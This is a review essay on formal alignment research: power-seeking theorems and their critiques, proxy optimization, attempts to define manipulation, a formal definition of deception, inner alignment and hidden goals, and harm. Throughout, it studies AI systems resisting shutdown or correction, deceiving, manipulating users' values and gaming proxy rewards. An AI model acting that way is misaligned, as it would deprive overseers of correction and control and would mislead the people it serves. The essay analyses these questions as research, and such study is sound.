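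A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, as the discount factor does in Nayebi's theorem. A policy selects an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes discounted reward.

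Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure this with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. POWER is roughly how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have.

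*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the theorems, gives a simple example. An agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each of the three outcomes is permanent. Each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

An agent that cares mostly about the distant future will go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Taking candy leads to one of them and waiting keeps the other two available, so taking candy is optimal with probability 1/3 and waiting with probability 2/3. Waiting also leads to more POWER. The candy state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward, while the waiting state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

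An agent with a discount rate near 0 compares only the reward for candy with the reward for the waiting state itself. Each is higher half the time, so the agent has no tendency to wait.

### The symmetry argument

The first versions of the theorems required rewards to be independent and identically distributed across states, as in this example. The published version replaced that requirement with a count of the ways the same rewards can be assigned to the states. Rewards of 9, 5 and 1 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. A far-sighted agent takes the candy in the two where candy is worth 9 and waits in the other four.

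The general proof works by swapping rewards. If candy is the best end state, swapping its reward with chocolate's makes waiting the better choice. Different orders stay different after the swap, so each order that favours candy has its own partner that favours waiting. Waiting is therefore optimal in at least as many orders as candy.

The same proof works whenever the outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, provided the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run, the action with more outcomes is then optimal for at least as many of the permuted reward functions as the other action. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

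Shutdown is usually a single state that an agent can't leave. If there are 99 other states where an agent could settle, shutdown is best in only 1 percent of the permutations. Turner and colleagues also apply the result to Pac-Man, where ghosts send the player to a "game over" screen. If the rules stay the same but rewards are attached to arbitrary states instead of the usual score, most reward functions still favour staying alive.

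An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death, because shutdown would prevent it from doing anything else. This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism.

But the connection between POWER and optimal behaviour is looser than the paper's title suggests. In one small environment in its appendix, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because gaining the extra POWER is a detour for most reward functions. In another case, keeping options open is harmless. A robot crossing a room that contains a vase tends not to break it immediately, since doing so would leave the robot with fewer options.

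### What "most" counts

Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to a count of permuted reward functions. They acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these functions than others. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, though it may be hard to find any that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks this gap defeats the argument for catastrophe. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. There are 24 ways to assign the four moral values to these acts, and helping is best in only six. Most permutations favour harming her, but this is no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to do so.

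The example shows that counting possible goals does not give the probability that a particular agent has them. To estimate that probability, we need to know how design and training determine the agent's goals. Thorstad does not prove that they will produce good goals, and many alignment researchers worry that they won't. The theorems don't provide evidence for that worry, so it needs separate support.

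The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely there but can never leave.

An agent that can shut down or choose between two other end states avoids shutdown in two thirds of the permutations. If the shutdown state is replaced by eight Dreamland states, in which the agent counts sheep forever, there are ten end states, and the agent enters Dreamland in 80 percent of the permutations. To people outside, an agent in Dreamland is hardly different from one that is switched off.

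If a sophisticated agent would treat all eight states as much the same, counting them does little to predict what it will do. And if it would in fact enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. A defender could answer that the outside world probably offers far more outcomes than any Dreamland, but this matters only if the agent's goals distinguish between those outcomes, which is itself a substantive claim.

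Thorstad complains that the theorems model agents too simply, treating them as clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to appreciate the reasons against doing so. This complaint is less convincing. An agent could understand those reasons without caring about them, and Bostrom's argument never depended on AI systems being ignorant of morality. Thorstad accepts that a system might lack moral motivation, but wants an argument that the deficit would be severe enough for it to try to overpower humanity.

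### What "power" leaves out

POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve goals, whether or not this affects anyone else. An agent can increase its POWER by walking into a room with more exits. Thorstad notes that an agent can shut itself down without contradicting the theorems if it regards shutdown as best.

The informal worry is about power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet understand when or why POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may favour keeping their options open but argues that disempowering people could remove options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

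The paper's definition of power is reasonable and follows one established philosophical account. But a reader who sees a proof that optimal agents tend to seek power could easily think of power over governments and armies, when the proof is about access to states in a model. The paper warns against the strongest version of this mistake: "Our results do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power."

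In a thesis abstract, Turner (2022) later summarized the theorems less carefully, inferring that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most of its possible goals conflict with people's. This inference treats a count of reward functions as a probability about an agent that somebody might build, and it assumes that the agent would act optimally for its goal.

### Weaker assumptions and second thoughts

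One response, Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumptions that the agent is optimal and sees the whole state of the world. It considered a range of decision procedures, from optimal to random. Its theorems depend on whether changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect a procedure from one outcome to another.

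For example, suppose an agent in the candy game reaches its best end state 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. It then waits 20 percent of the time when candy is best and 90 percent of the time when chocolate or the hug is best. So it is more likely to wait than to take candy in four of the six orders, the same number as for an optimal agent.

This removes an unrealistic assumption, but it still counts possible settings without showing which ones designers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give a trained agent different internal goals, in which case training with most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved.

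Turner later rejected how the earlier work treated reward. A May 2023 note at the top of the informal explanation calls it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but the trained system need not want reward. A child whose parents praise her for reading may come to love books rather than praise. We therefore can't predict what a system trained on a reward function will do just by finding the optimal policy for that function.

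The objection that a trained system may care about something other than reward is more damaging than the objection that real agents are not quite optimal. A slightly worse maximizer of reward would still behave much like the agent in the model, but a system that cares about something else might behave quite differently, even if its training went well by every available measure.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more favourable view of the informal claim and tries to identify what is true in it. Earlier theorems assumed that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards, or that the world has a particular structure. Tarsney instead uses decision trees that end in a limited number of outcomes, and allows the agent to have any utility function over them. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney chooses a utility function at random, using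 a method that favours no outcome over another and rules out almost no goals.

Tarsney proves that several formal notions of power are, to different degrees, convergent instrumental goals. But none of these notions can rank every pair of options, so knowing that an agent seeks power often doesn't help predict its choice.

Counting goals can fail to settle such a question. Suppose one option guarantees tea, and another gives coffee or juice with equal probability. If the three drinks are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order, tea is better than the gamble when it is worth 10 or 8, which is four of the six orders. If they are worth 10, 2 and 0, tea is better only when it is worth 10, which is two of the six. The guarantee is better under most goals in the first case and the gamble is better under most in the second, so the answer depends on which goals are counted.

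Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the extreme case, one option would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, so that option is at least as good as every other, whatever the agent wants. This argument partly answers Thorstad, because it concerns the situation people fear most. But it assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of AI systems.

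*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned in a loose sense, so pointing out that training is imperfect is not enough to show that an agent would disempower people. To do that, the agent would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern.

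Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone cancer to find a cure faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can identify such a plan as wrong, a possibility sometimes left out of earlier thought experiments. But it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because answering a question is different from acting under pressure to achieve a goal.

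### Maximizing part of what matters

Thorstad's paper also describes a system that engineers trained to put a red toy brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded the system for how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and then let it fall. Like the planners of the Soviet nail factory, the engineers had rewarded a proxy for what they wanted.

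In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a general model of such failures, which the philosopher Sven Neth examines in detail in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some. More of any feature is better but uses more resources, which are limited. Each feature also has a lower bound.

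Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the state converges as the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound. If an omitted feature were above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

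Maximizing a proxy that omits part of true utility isn't always bad. In Neth's example, true utility is x + 2y, the cost constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. The proxy ignores x, but putting everything into y also maximizes true utility.

In Neth's main example, x is happiness, y is beauty, and neither can fall below zero. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. The best possible state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19. Happiness and true utility are then both about 4.25.

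Maximizing the proxy lowers true utility if the optimization starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6. If it starts at (2, 2), where true utility is only 4, maximizing the proxy raises true utility slightly, even though the optimizer destroys all beauty.

If the optimizer spends the unused resources first, most of the gain comes early and almost all of the damage comes from the last step towards the maximum. Starting at (2, 2), it can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings true utility to 6. It then gives up both units of beauty to gain another quarter of a unit of happiness.

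### A condition both too weak and too strong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed Compactness as a general condition under which maximizing a proxy does harm. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds on features. For every such level, this set must be closed and bounded, meaning it includes its edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, no feature can keep falling without end unless true utility eventually drops below that level.

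They proved that Compactness is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any proxy and any level of true utility, however low, there is an omitted feature such that, if its lower bound is low enough, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or below and keeps it there.

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak because the theorem's result depends on the lower bounds being low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, but an optimizer that starts at (2, 2) still increases true utility because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −4, maximizing happiness would reduce true utility to about 0.32. The theorem therefore doesn't show how bad outcomes will be with the bounds the world actually has.

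Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If true utility can't fall below some level, then every state that meets the resource constraint has at least that much utility. The set of these states isn't compact, because their features can decrease without limit once the lower bounds on features are ignored.

Neth shows that Compactness has little to do with proxies by mapping x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)). The new function ranks all states in the same order, and the proxy still leads to the same corner. An optimizer that starts at (3, 3) still does harm, but Compactness no longer holds.

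Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound, so maximizing the proxy never reaches the best possible outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

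The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point. The best state without beauty has a true utility of about 4.25, which is worse than (3, 3) but better than (2, 2), so Actual Balance correctly holds for the first start and fails for the second. Neither condition depends on whether utility has a lower limit.

These conditions are a clear improvement, but much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. Maximizing the proxy drives the omitted features to their lower bounds, and Actual Balance requires that having one of them at its lower bound is worse than the starting state, so the conclusion follows in one step. It is harder to establish whether the condition holds for a given proxy in the real world. Neth finds it plausible, on the grounds that the world is already fairly well-rounded and people can't measure everything that matters.

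The results describe only where optimization ends, not how quickly things go wrong. The main model also has no uncertainty and no competing agents. Neth considers stopping optimization as soon as true utility starts to fall, which would avoid the worst outcomes in the example. But people would have to notice the decline in time, without being able to measure everything they value, and an AI system would have to let them switch it off.

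### Whether criticism corrects the bias

Published criticism has corrected much in both cases. The power-seeking theorems no longer assumed independent rewards when they were published in 2021, and no longer assumed optimality by 2022. Turner publicly rejected their relevance a year later. The compactness assumption took longer to address, as Neth's critique came about six years after the original proxy-goal model.

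Formal definitions made some of this criticism easier. Neth could test Compactness by calculating what happens from (2, 2), and Thorstad could add states to a model to see whether the conclusion still held. Nobody can test the informal claim that AI systems will seek power in this way, because it doesn't specify which systems, how much power, or power over what. A formalized concept may therefore receive more exact criticism than an informal one, which partly offsets the advantage it had in getting formalized.

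But corrections don't always reach the people who read the original. Turner's warning appears on the informal explanation, while the thesis abstract still contains the stronger claim. Thorstad's 2026 paper uses the 2021 model as its main example of a power-seeking theorem because most later theorems build on it. That choice is sensible, but it shows that the model is still central to the debate even though its lead author has stopped defending its relevance.

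Critics tend to revise existing definitions more than they change which concepts get defined. Tarsney replaced one formal account of power with another, and Neth replaced one condition on proxies with two. Adam Bales, a philosopher whom Thorstad cites, distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people. They could hold illegitimate power over people, leave them unable to build flourishing lives, or take away their influence over decisions that shape civilization. POWER measures none of these, although they are much closer to people's original worries about power-seeking.

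## Concepts without an accepted formal definition

Critics could test the theorems on power and proxy goals because those concepts had formal definitions. Other concepts that matter for alignment, such as manipulation, have no accepted formal definition. For each of these, perhaps nobody has seriously tried to write one, or every attempt has failed, or the word doesn't refer to a single thing.

### Neglect, failure and confusion

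If researchers have neglected a concept, a literature search should find few attempts to define it, and the first serious attempt may succeed quickly. Neglect supports the premise that researchers choose concepts partly for tractability, at least if they avoided the concept because it looked hard, but it is not evidence that the concept is muddled.

If researchers have tried and failed to define a concept, the literature should contain proposed definitions and counterexamples to them. It is a good sign if each new definition handles the old counterexamples and fails only in stranger cases. Failures also make the successes less impressive. Suppose a field has defined ten of its forty concepts. It has succeeded with every concept it attempted if nobody has tried to define the other thirty, but with only a quarter if people have tried and failed to define them all.

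If a term for an alignment concept doesn't refer to any single thing, people who agree on all the facts of a case will still disagree about whether the term applies, and changing a definition to fit some cases will make it wrong about others. This pattern would be the most direct evidence against the claim that alignment concepts are generally clear. Theorists may still be able to divide such a concept into parts and define each one, as Carnap did with confirmation.

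These explanations can overlap. Early failures may lead people to neglect a concept they once worked on. We would also expect a long run of failures whether a definition is hard to find or does not exist.

### What people mean by manipulation

Recent papers mostly define manipulation in words. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, often covertly, whereas persuasion can work through reasons that people consciously evaluate. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by language models, groups fifteen strategies under distorting information, exploiting emotions and pursuing hidden aims. Such a list is useful for spotting manipulation, but it doesn't explain what inventing an authority has in common with winning someone's trust by constantly indulging them.

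Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. On one influential account, manipulators intend to trick people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this account leaves out manipulation that emerges from an AI system's automated behaviour without anyone intending it. For example, a chatbot trained to keep conversations going might learn to make users feel guilty about leaving, though neither its engineers nor the chatbot meant to trick anyone.

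The lack of an accepted definition was once partly due to neglect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reported little work on what an AI system should optimize when it can change people's preferences. Neglect explains less now, because there have been enough attempts at a definition to fill a review.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI systems, wrote that review, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, in May 2026. He worries that an AI system with the goals of making people feel pleasure and respecting their norms might gradually change those norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. To rule this out, he wants a robust way to tell manipulation from good counsel, which can also change what people want.

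Byrnes suspects that people normally distinguish counsel from manipulation by imagining a free will that has no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But Ahmed's own desires have causes too, such as his upbringing and his hormones. The better an AI system could predict how everything it said would affect Ahmed, the less sense it would make to ask which of his choices were really his own. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

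### Comparing people with how they would have been

In 2024 the alignment researcher Max Harms proposed a stopgap that penalizes an AI system for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms admitted that this penalizes good influence as well as bad, and would discourage the system even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, because even plain facts can change what people want.

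Harms replied that the penalty covers only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The system could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plans but not their values. It shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that his criticism might be overstated, but said he still didn't have a good idea of how to give a brain-like system such an abstract goal.

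The reply shows that the stopgap is less restrictive than it first appears. But it relies on a clear boundary between values and plans, and one commenter observed that people mix the two. Someone who stops eating pork after reading an accurate report on farming may not know whether they now care more about pigs or have only learned how to act on an existing concern.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops a similar idea. It measures how far a person's preferences diverge from what they would have been under a baseline policy, and limits both the total divergence over a period and the shift in any one step. Suppose someone would choose a vegetarian meal 20 percent of the time under the baseline policy, and either an accurate report on farming or a fabricated one would raise this to 40 percent. The measured divergence is the same in both cases, so the limits restrict how much a system changes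 someone's preferences but not how it changes them.

The right baseline also depends on the context. For an educational system, *Constructive Alignment* suggests a comparison with a human tutor, since a student who learned nothing would be a poor standard. That is sensible, but choosing the tutor already requires judging which influences are acceptable, and this is a large part of what a definition of manipulation would have to settle.

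Another baseline Byrnes considers is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Counsel would move people towards those conclusions and manipulation away from them. He thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know whether such reflection has a definite result, or whether a person might go mad given infinite time. He also has no idea how to train a brain-like system to care about this baseline.

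Some of his objections are counterexamples to a definition, and others are doubts about whether anyone could build the definition into the particular kind of AI he studies. Only the counterexamples are evidence that manipulation is hard to formalize, because a concept can have a good definition that nobody knows how to train a system to follow.

### Empowerment and agency

Empowerment is roughly an agent's ability to control its future. Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that an AI system should try to empower people. Byrnes took him to be suggesting that a system would learn what it means for others to manipulate it, then apply the same idea to people. Byrnes doubted that this would work. A system that wants paperclips will resist any attempt to change that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. People, unlike that system, are still working out what they want, and they object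 to some influences on that process while welcoming others.

Cannell answered that he had never meant this. He does expect powerful systems to learn to empower themselves, but he thinks this alone would make them dangerous. He also said that empowering people isn't the same as not manipulating them, and that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He compared this to the trade-offs parents face with children, and thought any approach to alignment would have to deal with such trade-offs. His answer means that empowerment can't serve as a definition of manipulation.

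Abram Demski has a different account of agency, which he calls Vingean, in which people recognize an agent when they can predict what it will achieve better than how. For example, a novice can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves. Byrnes points out that someone an AI system had brainwashed into loving paperclips could still pursue them with clever and surprising plans. That person would count as a Vingean agent, so checking for Vingean agency wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

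Demski replied with a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen: if you learned that you would later give a claim a probability of 80 percent, you should give it 80 percent now. Logical inductors approximately satisfy a similar condition. People usually trust their future opinions this way, except when they expect to be drunk, forgetful or lied to. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it satisfies the principle. Many people know they would want more heroin after trying it, but refuse it because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

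This may be a better way to think about the problem, because it replaces a question about uncaused choices with one about which changes people would trust in advance. But Demski says it is only convenient terminology, and that what makes a change legitimate is probably as complex as human values. The mathematics describes what it means to trust a future opinion, but doesn't specify which opinions deserve that trust.

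### Indifference to what people end up wanting

The approach Byrnes finds most attractive is an AI system that gives people relevant information but has no goal for what they end up wanting. The information might still change their desires, but the system wouldn't have chosen it for that purpose.

He objects because he wants AI systems to discover and explain important, unfamiliar truths, especially about AI safety. A good explainer notices where listeners are confused and tries different ways of helping them. This means trying to change their beliefs, which are entangled with their desires. He doubts that a brain-like system could explain a difficult idea without caring whether anyone understood it.

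Two commenters suggested narrower versions. One proposed that the system should aim for people to understand all the evidence and arguments it has found, but not for them to accept any particular conclusion. The other proposed letting it influence beliefs only in permitted ways, which would often mean answering the question without considering what people might do with the answer.

Aiming for understanding rather than agreement is a good answer to much of the objection. A biology teacher can check that students understand the evidence for evolution without grading them on whether they believe it. But nobody has time to hear everything a powerful system has found, so the system would have to decide what to explain first, and those decisions could influence people's conclusions.

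Another proposal comes from a report by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to elicit what AI systems know. A commenter explained, with low confidence, that the system considers the future versions of a person that would exist after each action it might take, and that it takes an action only if these versions would approve on the whole. For example, the system wouldn't show an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it comes to love paperclips, because people who never saw it could ask what it does and would be horrified.

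The result depends on how much weight each future gets. In one of the commenter's examples, a single experience would increase someone's concern for cats by one unit, and no experience would increase their concern for dogs. If futures with and without the experience get equal weight, the person's concern for cats rises by half a unit. If the experience is strange and hard to arrange, futures that include it might get less weight, and the increase would be smaller. The commenter also expected the proposal to produce terrible results for extremely intelligent systems if it relied only on future humans.

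### Whether there is anything to define

Byrnes guesses that manipulation, empowerment, agency, corrigibility and responsibility have no True Names, or at least none useful for alignment.

Wentworth thinks there may be one. In a comment on the review, he argued that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones and giving these to different parts of itself. A part working on one problem could make progress by taking over the other parts, but a mind whose parts constantly did this couldn't think effectively. He concluded that any powerful general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and that there may be one natural way to do this. He called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't identify the solution.

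Byrnes replied that human thinking isn't divided into parts in this way. He compared it to looking at one area of a large painting while keeping the rest in mind. Wentworth answered that people often become absorbed in a small task and forget why they started it. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, parts that share an overall goal can judge each other's influence by whether it serves that goal. A person talking to an AI system may have no settled goal by which to judge the system's influence.

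Other commenters questioned whether the concept of manipulation needs free will. One described an AI system that tells someone falsehoods that predictably give them false beliefs, which lead them to act in a way that serves the system's preferences instead of their own. This description uses only preferences, beliefs and predictions. Another commenter suggested that counsel benefits the person who receives it, while manipulation harms them and benefits someone else. But a doctor who tricks a patient into taking a necessary medicine benefits the patient and still manipulates them.

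Several people thought human judgment would be good enough. One proposed telling an AI system not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Another replied that a system whose goal was a future full of pink ponies would look for methods the user wouldn't consider manipulative at the time, but would have been alarmed to hear of beforehand. For similar reasons, Byrnes regards relying on human judgment as giving up on a True Name.

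The evidence shows that attempts to define manipulation have failed so far. It also gives some support to the stronger claim that there is no single thing to define, because the proposed definitions measure different things, such as how much someone changes or whether a system intended the change. The argument about free will doesn't establish that stronger claim. It shows that manipulation can't be interference with uncaused choices, but people may be drawing a real distinction and explaining it badly. Byrnes accepts that a confused intuitive concept can be close to a well-defined one, and that the search for a well-defined one is what matters.

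### Deception, which did get a definition

The commenter's example of an AI system telling falsehoods is a case of deception, which Adam Shimi had cited as a concept that was useful without a formal definition. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formally defined it in 2023 using structural causal games, which are diagrams where arrows between variables represent causes and players choose some of the variables. Under their definition, one player deceives another about a claim if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second believes the claim, the first doesn't, and the claim is false.

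*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief and intention only in terms of behaviour. Roughly, players believe a claim if they act as they would after observing that it was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. Players intend an outcome if it is their reason for choosing one policy over another, which is the case if they would be willing to switch to the other policy were the outcome going to happen anyway.

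*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* illustrates this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender but can't see which kind it faces, so it attacks if the defender retreats.

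An honest defender retreats when it is weak. It scores 3 when strong and 1 when weak, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A defender that bluffs, defending even when weak, scores 3 when strong and 2 when weak, averaging 2.9, so bluffing is better. If the attacker were never going to attack, an honest defender would score 3 every time and a bluffing one would still average 2.9. The defender would then prefer to be honest, which means its reason for bluffing is to prevent an attack. When a weak defender bluffs, the attacker acts as it would after seeing that the defender was strong. The attacker therefore has a false belief, and the defender has deceived it.

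Ward and colleagues also proved that their definition of intention has properties people would expect. For example, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports their proof that agents can't intentionally cause outcomes they can't influence. Wentworth wants this sort of evidence for a True Name, but a few theorems don't show that the definition would survive strong optimization.

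By design, the definition excludes accidental misleading. A chatbot that repeats a common myth from its training text may mislead many people without deceiving them. The definition also doesn't cover manipulation that creates no false beliefs, such as using guilt to keep someone in a conversation. Applying it requires specifying the players' options and goals, which is easy in a small game but much harder for a language model talking to the public.

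Deception shows that a concept without a formal definition can soon get a useful one. But deception also fits the selection argument, because it was probably the easiest part of manipulation to formalize. It involves a claim that is true or false, so a theorist can compare what someone believes with what is true. There is no similarly simple test for whether a change in someone's values was legitimate.

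### Whether a trained system has the intended goals

Engineers train an AI system by searching for one that scores well on an objective. The resulting system may pursue goals that differ from that objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match. "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which popularized the problem in 2019, defined a mesa-optimizer as a system that was found by a search and conducts an internal search.

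In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) considered this definition only semi-formal because nobody had defined "internal search". A route planner that compares thousands of routes clearly searches, but it is less clear whether a network does if it has memorized good routes for most journeys and makes small adjustments to them.

He suggested several replacements. One was to ignore goals and require a system to perform as well after training as during it. Another gave more weight to errors at important moments, since a system that rarely fails could still fail when it matters most. He also considered limits on how much a system can compute after training, and tests for whether it contains an explicit representation of its goals.

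Demski calls a definition tight if it covers everything dangerous, even if it also covers some harmless things. A strong enough guarantee of good performance after training would rule out hidden goals without requiring a definition of a goal. This qualifies the selection argument, because researchers can sometimes do without a definition of the original concept.

It is difficult to guarantee that a system has no hidden goal. Preferring simple systems might not be enough. A hidden goal and plans for pursuing it would take extra information to describe, but perhaps not much, because a system that predicts human writing already has to represent people with goals and plans. Preferring fast systems doesn't clearly help either, because a system could spread a long calculation over months of normal work.

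Michael Cohen proposed a more formal solution, in which the system answers only if all of, say, 100 candidate models agree, and otherwise asks a person. If at least one model is harmless and always right, the harmful ones can never force a bad answer. But by disagreeing, they can still control when the system asks a person. In Demski's example, a self-driving car might ask for advice in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. The assumption that one of the 100 models is always right is also unrealistic.

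Wentworth and Demski disagreed about which problems count as inner alignment. In one example, people ask a model to predict what a villain will do, and the villain acts so that an accurate prediction will manipulate the people who asked. Both agreed about what would happen in this case, but they classified it differently. Wentworth argued that the people had chosen a bad objective, since even a perfect predictor would cause the harm. He thought inner alignment properly covered only the manipulation of an imperfect search. Demski answered that a problem could involve both the objective and the goals that emerge from training.

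Demski admitted that he had offered only "a cloud of possible formal versions". Researchers have since defined some of the pieces. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Friedl and colleagues defined when training is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves open which of two goals a system will learn. In 2024 Alex Altair published a LessWrong post on formalizing how a system's agent-like behaviour relates to its internal structure. Neither the definition of an agent nor the definition of ambiguous training identifies the goal a particular network has learned.

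All three explanations seem to apply to inner alignment. Demski saw a shortage of formal work in 2021, the approaches he reviewed had serious flaws, and he and Wentworth disagreed about what the term covered. This disagreement may be the least serious difficulty, since researchers can prove guarantees about a system's behaviour before they agree on whether those guarantees count as work on inner alignment.

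### An argument that nobody can define harm

A proof that no adequate definition exists would be much stronger evidence than a list of failures. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no complete specification of harm is possible. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a system's specifications. H(O), the entropy of O, measures how uncertain someone would be about the classification without the specifications. Young's theorem is that

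I(O; I) < H(O),

which means that the specifications always leave some of this uncertainty.

The proof assumes what it needs to show. Young reasons that true harm must contain information the specifications lack because it is external to them. But something external can be copied exactly. If one person tosses a fair coin and another correctly records the result, the record contains the full 1 bit of information about the toss. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy but can equal it, and harm would need some special property to rule out equality.

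Young also proposes measuring the entropy of harm by how much people disagree, and imagines 1,000 medical cases with an entropy of 0.8 bits, of which a system captures 0.4. But disagreement is different from entropy, because if everyone agreed on which half of the cases were harmful, there would be no disagreement and the entropy of the classification would still be 1 bit.

Young's medical example is more useful than the theorem. A hospital can treat either one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate ones. Suppose the severe injuries count as 10 units of harm and each moderate case as 3. Treating the five leaves 10 units of harm, all suffered by one person, while treating the one leaves 15 units, with nobody suffering more than 3. The hospital should treat the five if it wants to minimize total harm, and the one if it wants to minimize the worst harm to any individual.

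Both rules are precise, so "minimize harm" has at least two formal versions, and people have to decide which they want. Formalizing the concept was useful because it made this choice clear, even though it didn't produce a single definition.

### Whether agent foundations is a well-defined task

The same question arises about whole fields. In June 2026, the LessWrong contributor Fernand0 published an argument, also listed under agent foundations, that the field is either a well-defined task or an ill-defined one. If it is well-defined, it would end as a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, like the theory of computation. If it is ill-defined, it would not, and the task might be meaningless, make sense only within some larger theory, or be a confused mixture of other tasks.

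Fernand0 illustrated the last possibility with someone in the early 1800s who tries to understand blueness by studying lapis lazuli, the sky, and the use of blue as a symbol of death in German Romantic poetry. Each has an explanation, but the explanations have little to do with each other, and nobody needs a general theory of blueness. Manipulation could turn out like this if lying, flattery, and gradual changes in values need separate accounts.

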